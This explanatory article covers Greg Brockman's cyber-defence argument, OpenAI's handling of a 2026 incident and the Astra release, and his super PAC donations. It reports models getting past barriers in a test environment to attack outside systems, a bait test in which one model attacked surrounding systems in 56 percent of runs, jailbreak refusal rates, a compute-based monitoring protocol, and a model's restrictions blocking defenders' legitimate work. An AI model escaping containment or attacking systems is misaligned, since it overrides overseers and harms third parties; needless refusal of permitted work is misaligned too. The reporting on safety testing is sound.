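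Brockman's best evidence is a small example. He asked ChatGPT to check his personal website, which was simple and which he expected to have few problems. In about 15 minutes it found 13, including settings that would have let attackers forge emails from him, and it fixed them in about an hour. But he needed nobody's permission to make those changes, while a hospital or a bank has decades of old software and many people who can block changes. Brockman knows this. He repeated to Stratechery a saying from the security world that offence is a technology problem and defence is a political one, and the first of his ten recommendations to companies is to get their leaders' commitment.

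OpenAI also can't control how long defenders keep their head start. Developers of open-weight models publish them for anyone to download, so nobody can reserve them for defenders. Brockman wrote that such models were only a few months behind the best ones in hacking, and that another, due at the end of August, seemed likely to "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills* used a link in his post to identify that model as GLM-5.3, by the Chinese company Zhipu.

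Open models have helped defenders as well. Hugging Face first tried an American model against the July attack, but its safety restrictions made it useless, so the company turned to an earlier Chinese model, GLM-5.2. This supports Brockman's view that strict limits can hurt the wrong people. It also means that OpenAI's restrictions on its own models hinder defenders who aren't yet on its list.

If attackers eventually get the same tools, a head start is only worth having if defenders can use it to gain a lasting advantage, and Brockman thinks they might. OpenAI is starting to train models to write "superhumanly secure code", and he expects models that are good at mathematical proofs to verify that software is secure, which people have rarely managed. He has also asked whether defenders could use ten times as much computing power as attackers. These are hopes for now, and he wrote only that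 AI "may" change the economics in defenders' favour. OpenAI was just as cautious when it adopted the idea as policy in October in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, which called the defenders' advantage "meaningful but potentially temporary".

His argument is therefore a good reason to give defenders strong models early, but a weaker reason to think that everybody can safely have them later. Critics also noticed that OpenAI sells the remedy he recommends, though he told readers to consider competitors' products too. Gizmodo's *The Solution to AI Doing Bad Cybercrimes Is Even More AI* mocked his advice in its headline, but conceded that he might be right about AI attackers beating human defenders.

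### Thompson's challenge

In their September interview, Thompson asked Brockman why OpenAI hadn't taken its own advice. Thompson said that if the defender's window had been open for some time, OpenAI had missed it too. It had announced its programme for defenders in February, he said, but had not used its models to check whether its own test environment was secure.

Brockman replied that the environment did have barriers and that the models had been very creative in getting past them. He then blamed a wider instinct to restrict powerful models, which he said had delayed defenders. He also argued that an earlier effort would have achieved less because the models of a few months before were much weaker. He added that early in 2026 OpenAI had assigned some of its best engineers to build a new, much more secure test environment, and that they had built it.

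He did not say whether the July tests ran in that new environment. If they did, it wasn't secure enough, and if they didn't, OpenAI had a better one and wasn't using it for its most dangerous tests. His point about restrictions is no answer to Thompson either, since nobody was restricting OpenAI's access to its own models. The argument about weaker models is better, but the July models were strong enough to find the holes, so OpenAI could presumably have used them to find those holes first.

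Brockman largely conceded Thompson's point, although Thompson may have overstated it. OpenAI says it had tested and validated the environment, and that the models got through by combining flaws nobody knew about. Brockman said the company's culture had changed since the incident. He also said OpenAI had moved a quarter of its production engineers to securing the company and had used Astra, its next major model, to search its systems for weaknesses.

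### The pause and the release of Astra

OpenAI's most expensive response was to pause some of its training. On 18 August 2026, it disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It also introduced monitoring that uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it watches. If the monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

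The largest run was still on hold on 26 August. OpenAI restarted it two days later, saying the new safety and security requirements were in place.

Accounts differ on whether OpenAI closed its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported that the team was closed at the end of July, according to Dent (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*. OpenAI says the team still exists. Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for particular dangers, such as biological and cyber risks, according to a correction to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. The Next Web noted that Brockman's admission about underestimating the models came after this reorganisation, but didn't argue that one caused the other. The models had already broken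 out by the end of July, so a change made then cannot have caused the incident.

Meanwhile OpenAI had a second problem. It announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold, the level above "High" in its framework. A model can reach it in either of two ways:

- It finds previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems and develops working attacks on them, without human help.
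- It plans and carries out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI paused Astra work that didn't meet stricter security requirements and told the White House that it would delay the model's release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes this as possibly the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks.

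On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026). Experts had watched the model find unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turn them into working attacks. OpenAI can release a model with this rating only if it judges that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", and it decided that they did.

The evidence it gave was encouraging. When testers tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test modelled on the July incident, which baited models to attack the surrounding systems. Without its usual safeguards, Sol took the bait in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did.

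Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve, though OpenAI has further filters for those. The larger weakness is that OpenAI wrote the tests and judged the results, only weeks after finding out how badly it had underestimated its models. It had promised on 7 August to involve government agencies and AI safety organisations in testing, but OpenAI itself decided to release Astra. It launched the model on 3 September, two days after publishing the rating, which left outsiders little time to object.

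OpenAI did limit the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, with more defenders to get access later. This applies the defender's window in practice and makes the release easier to justify than a Critical rating alone would suggest.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI was already rewriting its Preparedness Framework when it released Astra under that framework. Most of the document dates from 2023, when many of the dangers it describes were theoretical. In August, before the release, Altman said that the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", meaning that they did not reliably do what OpenAI intended.

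### Which decisions were Brockman's?

OpenAI published its posts about the incident, the pause and Astra under the company's name, without saying who had made each decision. Brockman did not run research, so other people probably decided when to stop and restart training. He ran products and infrastructure, so the launch of Astra, and perhaps the security of OpenAI's servers, was closer to his job.

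The campaign for the defender's window is much more clearly Brockman's. He made the case for it on his personal blog two months before OpenAI adopted the phrase in its policy proposals. On the day of Astra's launch, OpenAI gathered 300 security leaders at its headquarters. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI is hosting 300 security leaders at its HQ on Thursday*, expected Brockman to announce wider access to the company's tools for critical infrastructure at the event. In October OpenAI asked governments to require AI developers to secure their systems, although Brockman had personally funded opponents of AI regulation.

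In November 2026, a headline in The Information linked this campaign to a conflict over safety: *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety*. The headline alone doesn't show who opposed him or what they disagreed about.

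## What political groups did he fund, and why was it disputed?

In 2025 Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to Leading the Future (LTF), a political group that backs candidates who favour light regulation of AI. They gave another $25 million to MAGA Inc., which supports President Donald Trump. Brockman's largest earlier donation was $5,400 to Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign, according to Attack of the Fanboy, an entertainment site. The LTF gift caused more trouble inside OpenAI than the MAGA Inc. gift, because the company says it supports regulation and some employees thought Brockman, its president, was paying to prevent it.

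### Super PACs and Leading the Future

Both groups are super PACs, which may raise unlimited sums from people and companies and spend them on advertising for or against candidates. They may not give money to candidates or coordinate their spending with them, and they must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). US law limits what a person may give directly to a candidate. The most anyone could give Clinton for the 2016 primary and general election together was $5,400.

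LTF launched in August 2025 with about $100 million in funding, according to *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). Besides Brockman, its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which is an investor in OpenAI, and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir. Its two leaders were Josh Vlasto, who had worked for the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer, and Zac Moffatt, who had worked for the Republican Mitt Romney. The group has an arm for each party, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans. Its affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, doesn't have to name its donors.

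LTF said at its launch that it would oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China overtake the US in AI. It mainly opposed state laws, which its leaders called a "patchwork of regulation". They wanted Congress to pass a national standard that would override state laws (pre-emption), and the group and its nonprofit spent $10 million campaigning for this.

OpenAI's position was similar at the time. Earlier in 2025, it and Andreessen Horowitz had supported a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which the House of Representatives passed and the Senate removed.

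LTF's spokesman says it wants a "strong, responsible national regulatory AI framework". One national law would be simpler for companies than fifty state laws, and someone can want federal law to override state laws without wanting AI to go unregulated. But if Congress blocked the state laws and replaced them with a weak national law, AI companies would have fewer rules to follow. Critics of LTF expect this to happen, and the candidates it supports give them some reason to. Rozen (2026) noted in the Reuters report *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation* that two of them, Julia Letlow in Louisiana and Amanda McKinney in Washington state, campaigned against "heavy-handed" AI regulation.

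### The campaign against Alex Bores

LTF's best-known fight was over the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Alex Bores, a state assembly member, had co-written New York's RAISE Act, which requires developers of the most powerful AI models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. He also thought states should remain free to pass such laws.

LTF spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). That was about half of what Think Big had spent on ten Democratic House races, by the Revolving Door Project's count. Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic, spent about $15 million to support him.

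Bores came second with 35 percent of the vote, just over 4,000 votes behind Micah Lasher. In a race that close, $8 million of advertising may have made the difference, but that is hard to tell because Public First outspent LTF and Lasher had the endorsement of Jerry Nadler, the district's long-serving congressman. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so LTF's victory didn't send an opponent of regulation to Congress.

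The campaign may also have been meant as a warning to other politicians. LTF took its approach from Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC for which Vlasto is a spokesman. Sledge (2026), in the Intercept analysis *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes the approach as building a huge fund, punishing candidates who support unwelcome rules and rewarding friendly ones in both parties. Legislators thinking of writing an AI law now knew that it could bring an $8 million campaign against them. But the attention also helped Bores's cause. He told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

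Oddly, LTF has also endorsed the RAISE Act, despite spending millions against the man who sponsored it.

### How much the Brockmans gave, and why

The Brockmans gave LTF $25 million, though some accounts say $50 million. LTF had announced that the couple would give $25 million in 2025 and another $25 million in 2026, and in February it told the New York Times to expect the second payment in the first quarter. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that the money did not arrive in that quarter or the next. The Times reported on 30 September that the couple had backed out, and three weeks later Rozen still put their total at $25 million. The couple's two gifts in 2025, only one of which went to LTF, total $50 million, which may have added to the confusion.

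Andreessen Horowitz and its founders had together given LTF $50 million, according to FEC records that Rozen cited. The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group critical of LTF, calculated that the Brockmans' gift was about a third of the $75 million LTF had raised by June.

The couple gave to the super PAC MAGA Inc. in September 2025 and were its largest donors that year, according to the Revolving Door Project. Trump cannot run for president again, but the group can still spend money to support his allies.

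Brockman defended both gifts in an interview with WIRED in February 2026. He said that OpenAI's mission was "bigger than companies, bigger than corporate structures", and that making AI benefit everyone was "the most important thing". He said he was spending more on politics because the public was turning against AI. Gizmodo's *OpenAI President Defends Trump Donations, Refuses to Comment on ICE*, a hostile account of the interview, cited a 2025 Pew poll in which 57 percent of Americans rated AI's risks to society as high.

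This explains why Brockman wanted politicians to support AI, but not why he thought these two groups would make it benefit everyone. People who want strict safety laws also say they are trying to make AI go well. His reasons are easier to follow for LTF, which works only on AI, than for MAGA Inc., which supports Trump on everything. When WIRED asked him about two people federal agents had killed in Minnesota that January, he replied only that AI was "a uniting technology". Gizmodo suggested that technology executives give to Trump to get government contracts and easier mergers, but it didn't name any favour that Brockman or OpenAI had received.

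Brockman has a financial interest in AI policy as well as an interest in the mission, because most of his fortune is his stake in OpenAI. Strict rules could delay the company's models and reduce its profits shortly before its expected stock market listing. He may sincerely believe that light regulation is best for everybody, but it would probably also make him richer.

### The employees' objection

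OpenAI's employees objected that Brockman's donation conflicted with what the company said about regulation. According to Wall Street Journal reporting that Stan summarised, they criticised it as an attempt by OpenAI's leaders to block AI regulation. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reported that employees pressed Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, in May 2026 at a meeting one of them described as tense.

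Some of them were also unhappy with OpenAI's own lobbying. The company had supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI developers from liability. It later dropped that bill and endorsed a much stronger one, SB 315. It suggested that SB 315, the RAISE Act and a California law could become the model for federal rules. Yildirim (2026) reported in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* that by September OpenAI was also backing two bipartisan bills in Congress that would force AI companies to accept independent audits. The objection to LTF grew stronger as OpenAI moved far from the ban on state laws it had supported in 2025.

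Brockman responded in a 2025 post that "being pro-AI does not mean being anti-regulation". In a May 2026 interview he said he didn't agree with all of LTF's spending decisions, though donors to a super PAC can't choose which of its campaigns their money pays for. He also signed Trump's AI safety agreement, in which six technology executives promised to work with independent auditors and to prevent their systems from hacking others. The agreement is voluntary and doesn't have the force of law. Charlie Blaettler of the Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC, told Rozen that some industry leaders "want to pay lip service to regulation" because they know what the public thinks.

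Several employees donated to the other side. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s*, found that OpenAI staff had given hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups backing him. In July a group of them pledged more than $200,000 to the Guardrails Alliance. Two Democratic organisers, Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix, had launched it in June with money from technology workers, unions and parents. It had about $5 million and hoped to raise $15 million, according to Constantin (2026), in *Guardrails Alliance*.

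The employees' pledge was less than one percent of what the Brockmans had given LTF, so it could do little to offset the spending. It mattered more as a public sign that people inside OpenAI disagreed with their president.

### Was it a personal gift?

OpenAI responded to its employees on 1 June 2026 in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*. The company said that it had never donated to a super PAC or a candidate, and that the Brockmans supported LTF "in a personal capacity". It also said that it "does not direct the activities of LTF, or have visibility into their operations", and that no outside political group spoke for it. Anthropic, by contrast, has given at least $40 million as a company to Public First's nonprofit.

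The claim about money appears to be true. FEC records list the gift under the Brockmans, and LTF has said that OpenAI has never funded it or its affiliates. The evidence against the claim comes from Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, a group LTF funded. In May he told Transformer that four entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". He later said that "the corporate funders all have a say", though they dealt with Vlasto and Moffatt, who ran LTF.

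Leamer may have said "OpenAI" when he meant Brockman. That would mean the company hadn't paid, but also that a senior person in the network didn't distinguish between the two. OpenAI replied that neither it nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI, but if LTF funds the nonprofit, some of the Brockmans' money may have reached it.

OpenAI's claim to be separate from LTF is weaker regarding the group's founding. Lehane has acknowledged that he was one of the people who advised LTF when it was starting, and says he is no longer involved. The Washington Times' *leading the future*, a topic page with text from Wikipedia, says that Lehane held talks before the launch with Collin McCune, the head of government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz. People in AI policy also believe that Lehane picked Vlasto to help lead LTF. Transformer asked OpenAI and LTF about this and neither denied it, which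 is suggestive but not proof. The Tech Oversight Project goes further and calls LTF Lehane's "brainchild".

OpenAI's 1 June statement is in the present tense, so Lehane's early role doesn't make it false. But the statement left out that role, which employees who wanted to know how the company was connected to LTF would have found relevant.

People could doubt that OpenAI's president can give $25 million to an AI super PAC as a private citizen, even if the company had played no part in founding LTF. OpenAI says that all its employees are free to donate and speak only for themselves when they do. This is a reasonable rule, and nobody took the staff donations to Bores as OpenAI's endorsement of him. Brockman's case is different because he helps decide what the company does, and politicians who deal with OpenAI know what he has funded. Although the money was his own, he also justified the gift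 by appealing to OpenAI's mission.

LTF softened its position on state laws at about the same time as OpenAI did. Build American AI endorsed SB 315 shortly after OpenAI did, when the bill had already passed. This could mean that OpenAI still had influence over LTF, but LTF might also have been reacting to public opinion, and it kept supporting candidates who opposed strict rules.

The statement still pleased some employees. Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, welcomed it and said he disliked much of what he had heard about LTF. Shantanu Jain, another researcher, was glad that staff could now show it to people in Congress. The statement also criticised astroturfing, which means disguising a paid campaign as a grassroots one. Days later, Build American AI admitted that one of its contractors had been behind several anonymous accounts on X.

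### The dropped donation

Ten days after the statement, Brockman wrote to OpenAI's staff on Slack that he felt "terrible about the fact that LTF keeps reflecting on the company" and that he had become a distraction. He said he had been thinking hard about "how to turn the ship on it". He and Anna had given $25 million so far and had "no plans to donate more at this time". He never announced this publicly, and it became known only when the Times obtained the message.

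Brockman apologised for the effect on his colleagues. He did not say that LTF was wrong about regulation or that he regretted the first $25 million. He ruled out further donations only "at this time", so he could still give again later.

Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, credited the staff with the change, and the Guardrails Alliance attributed it to pressure from inside and outside the company. The timing mostly supports them, since the message came within weeks of the tense meeting with Lehane. But the second payment was overdue by the end of March, before that meeting, so the Brockmans may also have had other reasons to hesitate.

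Supporting LTF was also becoming embarrassing. In September, about a hundred Democratic campaign workers signed an open letter asking party leaders to reject LTF's money.

### The November elections

LTF could easily afford to lose the second donation. It had $31.5 million in its main account at the end of June, after giving $10 million to each of its party arms, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). It then spent little of this on the general election. LTF and Public First had spent $50.7 million on the primaries, but by late October only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, Sledge found. Campaign finance experts told him that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become.

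The Intercept's analysis also found that LTF had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

LTF spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Its largest spending on a competitive race was in South Carolina, where two linked super PACs spent $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that AI and crypto super PACs won all the races where their candidates were already certain to win, but most of their money in competitive races went to candidates who lost. Fairshake, the model for LTF, took credit for removing the Democratic senator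 Sherrod Brown in 2024. Brown won in the midterms, although the crypto industry spent $64 million to keep him out.

Public First overstated the results when it called them "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Most of the Republicans whom either AI network supported in close races lost, including those on Public First's side, and they might have lost regardless of their views on AI. Voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures that night, which is clearer evidence that the public had turned against the industry.

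Brockman said he was giving money because public opinion was moving against AI, and it kept moving that way. In October, Altman concluded that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future had just over $20 million left after the election.
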